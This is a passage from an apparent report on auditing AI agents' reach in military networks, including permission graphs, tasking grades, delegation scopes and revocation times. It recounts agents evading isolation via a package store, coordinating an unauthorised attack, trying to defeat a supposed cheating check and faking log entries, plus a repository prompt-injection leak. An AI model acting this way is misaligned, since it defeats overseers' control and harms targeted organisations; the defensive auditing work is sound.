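The take-grant model is fast, but Dacier and Deswarte object in *Privilege Graph* that it can't restrict which rights a user passes on, so the user can give away everything or nothing. They judge it poorly suited to practical use because most real permission systems are more selective. However, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, concludes that with extensions the model can find security flaws in existing systems. Dacier and Deswarte's solution is to make each point a set of privileges and each arrow a way for the holder of one set to acquire another. Finding out whether a right can spread then means searching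 for a path, as in the five-point example.

Harrison and colleagues point out that their 1976 result doesn't rule out determining how rights can spread in a particular system. An auditor who asks only what the AI can reach with current rights doesn't need to predict that spread, and breadth-first search always gives an answer.

If the AI can change permissions, the auditor can calculate an upper estimate of how many systems it can reach by assuming that every grant the rules allow will happen and that nobody ever revokes a right. A single point represents all the accounts the AI might create, with the most generous rights it could give them. The calculation has to end because the number of points is fixed and rights can only accumulate. The estimate may be far too high, and may even include every system. Even then, the auditor can look for the one or two rights responsible, such as control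 of the account server, and ask whether the AI needs them.

Harrison and colleagues also recommend removing trusted people from the table before testing it. A system administrator can usually grant any right to anyone, so if the administrator is left in, every AI appears able to reach everything. In a headquarters, though, an administrator who relies on the AI's summaries to approve access requests should probably be kept in.

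*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar-sounding result about the behaviour of AI agents. No checker can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt an action outside its permissions. The proof uses an agent that simulates another program and attempts a forbidden action only if that program finishes. The result doesn't undermine a count of reachable systems, because a system that enforces its permissions will refuse the forbidden action whether or not anyone predicted it.

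### Distance instead of a count

A single count of reachable systems would rank an AI that reaches forty supply databases in one office far above an AI that reaches one supply database and one fires system. Parisel proposes measuring how far apart an agent's permissions are within an organisation.

The method starts with an organisation chart in the form of a tree. For any two actions on different resources, the auditor finds the smallest unit that contains both resources and notes its depth *D*, counting the whole organisation as depth 0. The distance between the actions is

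*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Each step up the chart multiplies the structural part of the distance by four. Parisel works through an invented company, using *F* = 1.75 for the pairs of actions that matter most:

| Smallest unit containing both resources | Depth | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One office within Finance | 3 | 0.0137 |
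| Finance | 2 | 0.0547 |
| Operations, which includes Finance and Engineering | 1 | 0.2188 |
| The whole company | 0 | 0.8750 |

An agent's direct radius is the largest distance between any two actions it can take itself. Its effective radius also includes the actions of other agents it can influence. One agent in the example can write wire transfers and write to a queue of signing authorisations. Both resources belong to Finance, so its direct radius is 0.0547. A second agent reads that queue and a software release document in Engineering. Because the first agent can influence the second through the queue, its effective radius is 0.2188, four times its direct radius.

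The increase shows that the agent's influence has spread from Finance into Engineering, which a count could easily hide. But both agents remain well under the example's limit of 0.5, and Parisel needs a separate test to flag them as a danger. That test detects that an authorisation in the queue can release the document the other agent uses.

The distance measure would be a poor substitute for a count in a command network. An agent with only one permitted action and no influence over other agents has a radius of zero by definition, even if that action is firing a rocket launcher. The distance between reading a file and deleting it is also zero, a limitation that Parisel acknowledges. The sensitivity labels don't cover physical safety. The result also depends heavily on the organisation chart. If the company added a layer of management between Operations and its departments, with Finance and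 Engineering under the same new manager, the distance between Finance and Engineering would fall to a quarter of its old value, even though no permission had changed.

An auditor can get most of the benefit without the formula by reporting the count and naming the boundaries that the AI's chains cross, such as those between supply and fires or between two divisions.

### Impractical paths

Many chains in an access graph would be very hard to use, and counting them could make almost every AI look dangerous. To use one, an intruder might need to guess which of several hundred workflows touches the right database, or forge a record in a format that few people understand.

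Some of this complaint applies to counting paths, which an auditor should avoid anyway. A chain of ten stages with two interchangeable servers at each stage contains 1,024 different paths but only 20 servers. Breadth-first search counts each server once, however many paths lead to it.

The complaint still holds for a system that the AI can reach only by a difficult path. The usual reply is to give each arrow a difficulty and look for the easiest path to each system. Dijkstra's algorithm finds these paths quickly. It is related to breadth-first search, but always extends the easiest path found so far. Dacier and Deswarte also suggested extending their graph to estimate security numerically. In the five-point example, the auditor might give difficulty 0 to the arrows that the AI and the server use every day, and difficulty 1 to the arrow from the target database to the fires system, because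 the AI would have to invent a target that gunners would believe.

The hardest single step in a path is likely to be a better guide to whether an AI could complete it than the sum of the steps' difficulties. Ten easy steps in a row might bore or exhaust a human intruder, but software can repeat them easily. With a small change, the algorithm can find the path whose hardest step is easiest.

Difficulty also depends on the skill of whoever is trying, and AI systems are becoming more skilled. SpecterOps' *Mythos, Machine-Speed Exploitation, and the Growing Importance of Identity Attack Paths* (2026) responds to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model. In it, the company's technology chief, Jared Atkinson, argues that AI makes networks more dangerous without creating new paths, because existing paths already work and AI gives attackers more places to start and lets them move faster. SpecterOps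 sells software for finding such paths, and the article contains no measurements. The argument is still persuasive, because a difficulty score based on how long a human intruder needed a few years ago could make an AI's reach look much smaller than it is.

Weights also mix likelihood into a measure of reach. The auditor can reduce this problem by keeping the unweighted count as the upper limit and reporting the reach at each level of difficulty beside it. In the five-point example, the auditor would report that the AI can reach three systems through everyday operations, and four if it can also forge a believable target.

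## Grading privileges and tasking rights

The auditor also has to grade what the AI can do in each system it reaches, because access may mean reading one page or giving orders. Commercial platforms already grade permissions, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives two examples. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, ranks its roles as Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin, while Amazon's cloud service sorts every action into classes that run from List to Permissions management. Neither scale covers sending a fire mission to a howitzer crew, so a command network needs a grade for tasking, as well as one for advice.

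### Five grades

| Grade | What the AI can do | Example | Evidence for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | See data | Open intelligence reports | The archive returns a report to the AI's account but refuses an edit |
| 2. Recommend | Put advice in front of someone who can act on it | Rank targets for a fires officer | The advice appears in the staff's regular work, and nothing happens until a person acts |
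| 3. Change records | Add, edit or delete data that others use | Move a target's grid reference | An edit to a dummy record appears on another user's screen |
| 4. Change permissions | Decide what accounts may do | Give itself access to an order system | The AI's account can add a dummy account to a group |
| 5. Task | Send an instruction that a unit, sensor or weapon system will act on | Send a drone to a valley | The receiving system accepts a harmless test order |

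A right's grade depends on the largest effect it can complete, not on its name. For example, a camera tower may automatically turn towards each new entry in a target database. Permission to edit that database is then grade 5, rather than the grade 3 its name suggests, because anyone who can add an entry can turn the tower.

Wrong labels can defeat a security control. In a test reported in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got past a security layer for AI agents. All 60 used one of two kinds of tool for sending data out of an organisation, and the test's classifier had labelled both kinds as ordinary writing.

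If a test request fails, the auditor should check whether the agent or something outside it refused the request. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used open-source agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. In all four, the file-access controls ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code might be able to bypass the controls. As with approvals, the auditor should count a "read-only" setting as a limit only if something outside the agent enforces it.

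A higher grade does not always include the lower ones. For example, an account that relays orders to forty trucks may be unable to open any intelligence reports. An account at grade 4 may have no tasking rights but be able to give itself several. The auditor should therefore report how many rights the AI has at each grade, and list separately any tasking rights it could give itself.

The count covers every right the AI holds, including those it never uses. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also describe a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one repository. The job needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can open. The paper also cites a study of 544 scenarios in which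 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

### Counting tasking rights

For each tasking right, the auditor records who would accept the instruction, what kinds of order it covers, which approvals the recipient enforces, and whether anyone can undo the effect. A fictional agent that helps with reconnaissance and supply might have these rights:

| Order | Recipients | Approval enforced | Can anyone undo it? |
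|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to a point and film | 4 drones | None | Yes, by recalling the drone, but the enemy may have seen it |
| Change a delivery route | 3 convoys, with 36 trucks | Convoy commander can refuse | Yes, until fuel runs short |
| Cancel a medical evacuation flight | 2 helicopters whose schedules update automatically | None | Only if someone notices in time |
| Fire on a grid reference | 6 howitzers | Officer's signature, checked by the fire control computer | No |

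By itself, this agent can redirect four drones and ground two helicopters. It could also send three convoys the wrong way or fire six howitzers, but only if a person agreed. The convoys count as three recipients because three commanders decide whether to accept the new route. The table should also include the number of trucks, since it shows how many vehicles one bad decision would move.

An auditor can easily overlook the helicopter row because the right to cancel an order may not look like the right to give one. Searching only for rights to launch, move or fire will miss the rights to cancel, delay or hold.

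An account that can only tell a drone where to film is less dangerous than one that can also land it or switch off its camera, so the auditor should record which kinds of order each account can give. The receiving system's list of accepted messages is a good place to find them. If that system enforces a limit, such as no flights more than 10 kilometres from headquarters, the auditor should record the limit with the order.

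An approval protects the recipient only if the AI can't supply it and it applies to one exact order. Muruaga describes a suitable design where each approval works once, expires, and carries a digital fingerprint of the action, its target and its details. If an agent changes the coordinates after the officer signs, the fingerprint no longer matches and the system refuses the order. An auditor can test this by getting approval for a harmless dummy order, changing one digit, and submitting it.

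The auditor should record both how long it takes to notice an order and how long it takes to undo it. An operator might be able to recall a drone in a minute, but if nobody checks the flight list for an hour, the drone will probably have finished its flight.

### Reach through recommendations

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). If he is right, the AI systems he was describing have no independent tasking rights over weapons, but they may still influence which targets people shoot at. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) reports that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover AI that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

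The possible reach of a recommendation is the set of orders its readers can release. If a fires officer with authority over six howitzers reads an AI's target list, a bad entry could lead to fire from all six. The protection the officer provides depends on how often reviewers accept the AI's advice unchanged and how long they spend on it.

The acceptance rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations and 95 are right. A careful officer accepts 95 and a careless one accepts all 100, a difference that ordinary monthly variation could easily hide. If the auditor plants 20 wrong recommendations during an exercise, the careful officer rejects all 20 and the careless one accepts them all. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is therefore a much better measure of the protection they provide.

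Review time is most useful for checking whether a proper review was possible. If the supporting reports take three minutes to read and the typical approval takes 15 seconds, most reviewers can't have read them. A long review time is weaker evidence of a proper review, because the officer may have been doing something else.

Some targeting software already has a step where it could record these figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that shows targeting staff where an AI has detected civilians and lets them confirm or reject what the AI adds. A log could record each choice, how long it took, and whether the user opened the underlying image.

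Even a complete log would miss the options that the AI never showed anyone. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts this problem with ordinary overreliance, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. Software that sorts the options first can narrow the choice without the commander knowing. To measure this effect, the auditor can give the same raw reports to a second team working without the AI and count the serious options that appear only on that team's list.

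These rates describe likelihood, not reach, so they belong beside the count of howitzers and should not reduce it.

### Experiments on reliance

The few experiments with military participants give less support than one might expect to the fear, often voiced by critics, that officers will approve whatever a machine suggests. However, none of these experiments closely resembles months of work in a headquarters.

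*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst and made it right or wrong at random.

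The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are small partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

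The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds, but this probably overstates their distrust. The figure is based on 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). It therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the experimenters told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they were told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. An auditor should therefore note what a headquarters tells its staff about the AI's reliability, because that may change how closely they check it.

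A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, and that more detailed information removed the difference. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

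That comparison measures whether people trust an AI less than a colleague, not how many bad recommendations they would stop. The effect of detailed information could also help an attacker, because someone who controls the AI may control its explanations too. A false target with three convincing reasons may be harder to reject than one with none.

In an Australian experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*), AI advice made no detectable difference to officer cadets' decisions. Each of the 81 cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon, watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those of an object-recognition AI, and some of those labels were wrong. The cadets seem to have relied on what they saw in the clips, which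 a headquarters officer can't do with only the AI's summary of a distant event. A study of 81 people could also miss a modest effect.

Officers' opinions of AI are weaker evidence than their decisions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes and remained under some human control. An officer could sincerely hold that view and still approve a target in 15 seconds on a night shift.

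The evidence from actual operations is disputed. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, describes reports that Israeli operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, a system that identified suspected fighters in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later newspaper investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds are probably incorrect. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the logs.

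Civilian experience gives more reason for concern. One vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the permission requests they saw, according to Parkinson and colleagues. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, and approving a file edit is unlike approving a strike. But the users were doing routine work with a familiar tool, and participants in the military experiments were not. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more overreliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers could therefore become worse at catching an AI's mistakes as the AI improves.

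An auditor can't assume from the experiments that reviewers approve everything, or use them to estimate what share of errors reviewers at another headquarters would catch. The report should mark the protection from human review as "unknown" until the auditor has tested that headquarters' own staff with planted errors.

### Harmless rights that combine

An agent can leak secret reports only if it can both read them and send messages. If it has both rights, it can send secrets to every address it can message. To cause such a leak, an attacker needs only a way to put instructions in front of the agent. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

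The brigade agent from the earlier access list would be vulnerable to the same attack if partner units write some of the secret reports it reads. Each of its rights probably looked reasonable to whoever approved it.

Other combinations are specific to command work. An AI that can edit both a target's location and the report supporting it could create a false target along with the evidence for it, and an officer who checked the report would find that it matched the location. Similarly, the right to draft an order is much more serious when combined with access to the account that signs orders.

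Sorting rights into classes makes it manageable to check every combination. Grouping 40 rights into eight classes, such as reading secrets, editing records and sending messages, reduces the number of pairs from 780 to 28. Eight classes were enough in one of Muruaga's tests, which covered email, calendars and files. The rules in that test prohibited seven pairs and eight longer sequences.

The longer sequences matter because an agent can avoid a prohibited pair of actions by adding a step. It might read a secret report, copy a passage into a shared draft, and then send the draft to colleagues who lack clearance for the report. A rule against the whole sequence would stop this, even though a rule against reading secrets and then messaging outsiders would not.

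Withdrawing a right may not end the danger, because the agent may remember what it has read. Parkinson and colleagues propose that a session keep a record of three properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. Once an agent has had one of these properties, it counts against the agent until the session ends and the system discards the agent's memory. The price of further access is multiplied by

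*s* = 1 / (1 − *k*/3)

where *k* is the number of properties the session would then have. The multiplier is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. The paper presents this as a design for others to develop and gives no test results. An auditor can still use the three properties as a checklist, and a brigade agent that reads partners' reports has all of them.

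### Narrowing an agent's scope

Agents can also combine rights by passing work to one another. If a planning agent asks a second agent to summarise reports, the second agent might already have broad rights, or it might receive every right the planner has. Muruaga proposes a gateway, outside the AI models, that calculates a narrower scope of rights each time one agent delegates to another.

A scope has four parts: the resources an agent may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classifications of data it may handle (*D*), and the combinations of actions it may not perform (*X*). The gateway combines the first agent's scope with the one that the second agent's role allows:

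*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The second agent keeps only the resources, actions and classifications that appear in both scopes, and every prohibition from either one applies to it.

Each agent also has a blast radius budget. Before deployment, somebody gives every resource *r* a value from 0 to 1, called blast(*r*), for the harm that could come through it. An agent can use a resource only if that value fits within what remains of its budget:

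*BR*(*p*) = all *r* in *R*(*p*) for which blast(*r*) ≤ budget ceiling − budget already used

Suppose a planning agent may use a report archive (0.2), a draft queue (0.1) and a drone order system (0.6). Its ceiling is 0.7 and it has used 0.2, which leaves 0.5. It can still use the archive and the queue, but not the drone system, because 0.6 is more than what remains. The planning agent then delegates to a summarising agent whose role allows the archive and a weather feed. The archive is the only resource both agents may use. If the summarising agent has a ceiling of 0.5 and inherits the 0.2 already used, it has 0.3 left, which is enough for the archive.

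Muruaga proves that each agent in such a chain, however long, can use only resources that the agent before it could use. This holds because the scope can only shrink, the ceiling can't rise, and the amount already used carries over. If an attacker takes over the summariser, the damage is limited to resources the planner could have used.

This bound is useful, but it can be very loose because the set may stay the same size at every step. A planner with access to everything could pass on access to everything. The formula also covers only the resources in an agent's scope, not what those resources control. Giving a workflow server a value of 0.1 without tracing what it administers will produce a misleadingly small blast radius, so the search described in the previous section has to come first.

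Muruaga tested the gateway on public collections of attacks against AI agents. Some tests used prepared cases. In others, the experimenter inserted the attacker's command directly into a working agent's actions, so the result didn't depend on whether the attack would have worked on the model.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data (544 prepared cases) | 100% | 0% |
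| Direct harm (510 prepared cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending data or money out (hijacked agent) | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destroying data (hijacked agent) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records (hijacked agent) | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 60.4% figure matters most for a command network because those attacks needed only one action, of a type the agent was allowed to take. A drone order with the wrong coordinates would be one such attack, since the agent may send drone orders and the order involves no prohibited combination of actions. The gateway is therefore much better at preventing leaks than at preventing bad orders, because stopping those would require checking each order's contents.

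Protection against leaks also depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. The gateway discards its record of an agent's actions when a session ends, so an agent that kept its notes could read a secret in one session and send it in the next.

Security controls reduced how much legitimate work the agents completed. Across 949 pairings of a task with an attempted attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person giving approval. On banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% under the stricter setting. A headquarters that lost this much work would probably face pressure to grant exceptions, and every exception would enlarge the blast radius again.

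*Bounded Agents* is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Muruaga, who also designed the most elaborate attacks on the system. The tests simulate work such as banking, travel booking and office messaging, and nobody has yet checked the proofs by computer. Muruaga has published the code and data, so others can repeat the work. For now, the rules for narrowing scope are a sound model for an auditor, but the percentages may not carry over to a military network.

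### Weighting by consequence

A commander who receives five counts for each AI will probably ask which AI is the most dangerous. To answer with one number, the auditor has to decide how many read rights are as serious as one tasking right.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. They state that administrators choose these weights, which do not measure the probability of a break-in or the expected loss. The weights also ignore what the data contain, so reading a war plan scores the same as reading a routine notice. Their scheme handles sensitive data separately, through the three session properties.

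Mission-dependency methods set weights according to what a force is trying to do. One of the best known is Crown Jewels Analysis, from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Analysts start with a mission and list the tasks it requires, the information each task needs, and the computer systems that supply that information. At each link, they ask experts how badly a system failure would affect the task.

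A brigade that has to hold a river crossing, for example, needs drone video to find enemy artillery, and the video depends on the drone order system. If that system failed, the brigade might not be able to find the guns, so the system gets a high weight, while the payroll database gets a low one. For an AI, the auditor should also ask what would happen if the system kept running with false data, because staff usually notice a blank screen sooner than a wrong map. Each weight also needs a date, since a fuel database may matter far more the day before an advance than a week later.

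The weakness is that the experts' answers are judgments, and another panel might give different ones. Small changes in the weights can also alter a decision. Muruaga's gateway decides whether an action needs human approval by adding weighted scores for irreversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity, each from 0 to 1. If an artillery strike scores 1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the system asks for approval above 0.5, equal weights give a total of 0.47 and the guns could fire without approval. With weights of 0.6 for irreversibility and 0.2 for each of the others, the total is 0.68 and an officer has to approve the strike.

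Judgment is unavoidable in a weighted score, but the auditor can show how much depends on it by publishing the unweighted counts and then varying the weights. Take two fictional AIs:

| | Systems it can read | Systems it can change | Units it can task | Score with weights 1, 3, 9 | Score with weights 1, 3, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply assistant | 40 | 6 | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| Drone assistant | 5 | 2 | 3 | 38 | 101 |

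The supply assistant looks more dangerous with the first set of weights, and the drone assistant with the second. The order changes when one tasking right is worth about 16 read rights, because 5 + (2 × 3) + (3 × 16) is 59. The auditor can then ask the commander whether being able to send a drone anywhere is worse than being able to read 16 more databases. Most commanders could answer that fairly quickly, and those who disagreed would know that they disagreed about how much weight to give a tasking right.

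One AI will rank at least as high as another under any sensible weights if it has at least as many rights at every grade, over the same or more important systems.

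## Accounting for many copies of one model, and for speed

The access list, the search and the grades each describe one AI account. If a military finds a model useful, it will probably run the model in many headquarters under many accounts, and a fault in the model could do harm in all of them at once. For example, Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-supported command and targeting platform, serves the Joint Staff, regional commands and NATO allies, but all its language models had come from one company, Anthropic, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised that it would not be again.

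### The union of systems reached

Adding up what each account can reach gives too high a total, because headquarters share systems. The auditor needs the union, which is every system that at least one account can reach, counted once. Suppose a corps and its two divisions all run the same model:

| Whose AI can reach the system | Systems |
|---|---|
| Corps only | 6 |
| First division only | 4 |
| Second division only | 4 |
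| Corps and first division | 2 |
| Corps and second division | 1 |
| All three | 3 |
| Union | 20 |

The corps AI reaches 12 systems, the first division's reaches 9 and the second division's reaches 8. Those totals add up to 29, but some systems are counted more than once, and together the three AIs reach only 20 different systems. An auditor who measured only the corps AI would report 12 and miss the other eight.

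Breadth-first search finds the union if the auditor puts all three accounts in the queue at the start. The auditor should count tasking rights the same way. If two AIs can each send orders to the same four drones, the union contains four drones. But if two divisions each run their own installation of a fires program, the installations count as two systems, because each accepts or rejects requests independently.

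The union of the separate searches can miss systems when an order needs two approvals. If the corps AI can sign in to one approving officer's account and a division's AI can sign in to the other's, the two copies can release the order together but not alone, so separate searches would leave out the howitzers. The copies don't have to communicate, because two copies with the same fault may both approve the same wrong target. The auditor should repeat the search with all the copies' rights pooled and report any system that appears only then.

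A single failure might affect every copy or only a few, depending on whether the copies share a fault, read the same false information, or coordinate.

### Copies that share a fault

Copies of one model have the same flaws, but a flaw does harm only where something triggers it. If a model mistakes one type of fuel truck for a missile launcher, the mistake won't appear in a headquarters whose area has no such trucks. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps noticed a Maven algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. The auditor should count every account that runs the same version of the model, and note which accounts cover areas with similar terrain, climate and enemy equipment.

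Using a second company's model in some headquarters may do less to avoid shared faults than a commander would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one public set of four-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, where most questions had ten choices, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

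Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points after the researchers allowed for accuracy and some other traits. More accurate models also had more errors in common. In one unusual case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them. An auditor therefore can't assume that two models are independent just because they have different names.

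Some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would fool people too. The agreement is still a concern in war, because the enemy builds decoys to make a wrong answer tempting.

Kim and colleagues tested models on exam questions and job applications, not on satellite images. Their 60% figure also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong at the same time. Copies of one model presumably agree on errors at least as often as different models do, but the study didn't test this.

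The researchers also used some models to mark other models' answers. The markers overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A second AI that checks a target list could miss false targets for the same reason. The auditor should treat the second AI's approval as a control only after testing that AI with planted errors, as with human reviewers.

### Copies that read the same false information

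Even copies of different models can go wrong together if they all read the same false entry. To measure this, the auditor starts the search at the data source, finds every AI that reads it, directly or through another system, and then takes the union of what those AIs can reach.

Each source needs its own search. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. A computer could run 179 searches in seconds, but somebody would first have to find out who can write to each source.

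Outdated information can be as harmful as planted information. On the first day of the US air war against Iran in 2026, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). The article doesn't attribute the error to AI. But if three AIs read the same outdated record and all recommend striking the same building, their agreement isn't evidence that the record is right.

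Automatic distribution would make such errors harder to catch in time. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has supplied Maven's image analysis. He said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commands "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no person involved in producing that kind of report. If this happened as planned, the first person able to notice a false report may be a recipient, after every other command has received it too.

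### Copies that coordinate

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents taking a test of hacking skill exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which outside researchers wrote after examining the agents' records at OpenAI.

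Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the attack. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task but expected it to help the other agents.

The agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, using only the permission they needed to install packages. That permission would look harmless on an access list, and few auditors would count it as a way to send messages. The auditor should therefore draw an arrow from one copy to another wherever the first can write anything the second can read, even a file name.

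One message could redirect much of the group. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another posted a confirmation, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. METR also concluded that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, often because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Pooling the copies' rights does not capture this, since it counts what the copies are permitted to do together, not what they might learn from one another.

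Many of the agents also wrongly concluded from a research paper about the test that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the group put much of its effort into trying to defeat it.

### From a test to a headquarters

The Hugging Face figures are a poor forecast for a military network, because several features of the test made what happened more likely. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Tens of thousands of agents ran at about the same time, all with access to the same package store.

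The investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. The researchers had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and found that the agents were often unreliable.

But some of the differences are smaller than they look. A staff agent can also be given an impossible task, such as moving forty trucks for a division that has thirty. Agents in a headquarters may share message queues and document stores by design. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, and other companies' agents have reportedly done the same.

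The incident is strong evidence that agents can get around isolation that is documented but mostly not enforced, but very weak evidence of what share of a military's agents would join an attack. An auditor can use the pooled search as an upper estimate, then check whether the copies can communicate. One way is to use one copy's account to write a harmless phrase everywhere it has write permission, then search for the phrase from another copy's account.

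### Effects before a stop

The union covers everything the copies could affect if nobody stopped them. To estimate how much they would affect before somebody did, the auditor needs a rate and a time:

*E* = min(*A*, *r* × (*n* + *v*))

*E* is the number of effects before the stop, *r* is the number the AI can produce in an hour, *n* is the hours it takes someone to notice the fault, and *v* is the hours it then takes to revoke the AI's access. *A* is the number of assets available, such as drones or trucks, and "min" means the smaller of the two values.

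Suppose an agent sends a drone order every five minutes, the staff notice after 50 minutes that the orders are wrong, and an administrator needs another 10 minutes to revoke the account. The agent will have sent 12 bad orders. If it has access to only four drones, it can misdirect no more than those four, though it may misdirect each of them three times.

With many copies, the rates add up, and the time to revoke access can also grow. Suppose six headquarters each have one agent sending 10 bad orders an hour, and someone notices after an hour. If a central switch stops all six agents in five minutes, they will have sent 65 bad orders. If one administrator has to revoke the accounts one at a time, at 10 minutes each, they will have sent 95.

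Having many copies can also shorten the time it takes to notice mistakes, because more people see them. An officer in one headquarters who spots a bad order can warn the other five. This works best when the copies share a fault, because agents that are coordinating might hide what they are doing. In the Hugging Face investigation, about 7% of the records contained entries that agents had successfully faked, though all of these were small tests.

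The dates of that incident show why the auditor should record a revocation time for each system. The agents set up their main message board on the evening of 8 July and began the attack on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, but according to OpenAI, agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that date. About 50 agents found the board in its first few hours and 1,200 eventually used it, so a rate measured on the first evening would have been much too low. For copies that coordinate, the auditor should use the highest rate that the receiving systems would accept.

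Any delay between an AI's output and its effect gives people more time to step in. In the XVIII Airborne Corps' first experiment, in late 2020, passing a target digitally to a Marine missile system took 743 minutes. By August 2024 it took less than one minute, Brigadier General John Cogbill said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*. If the delay is *d* hours, the auditor replaces *n* + *v* with *n* + *v* − *d*, or with zero if that is negative. If noticing and stopping a fault takes 90 minutes, no false target would have got through at the 2020 speed, but nearly all would at the newer speed unless a person rejected them.

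### The claim of 1,000 an hour

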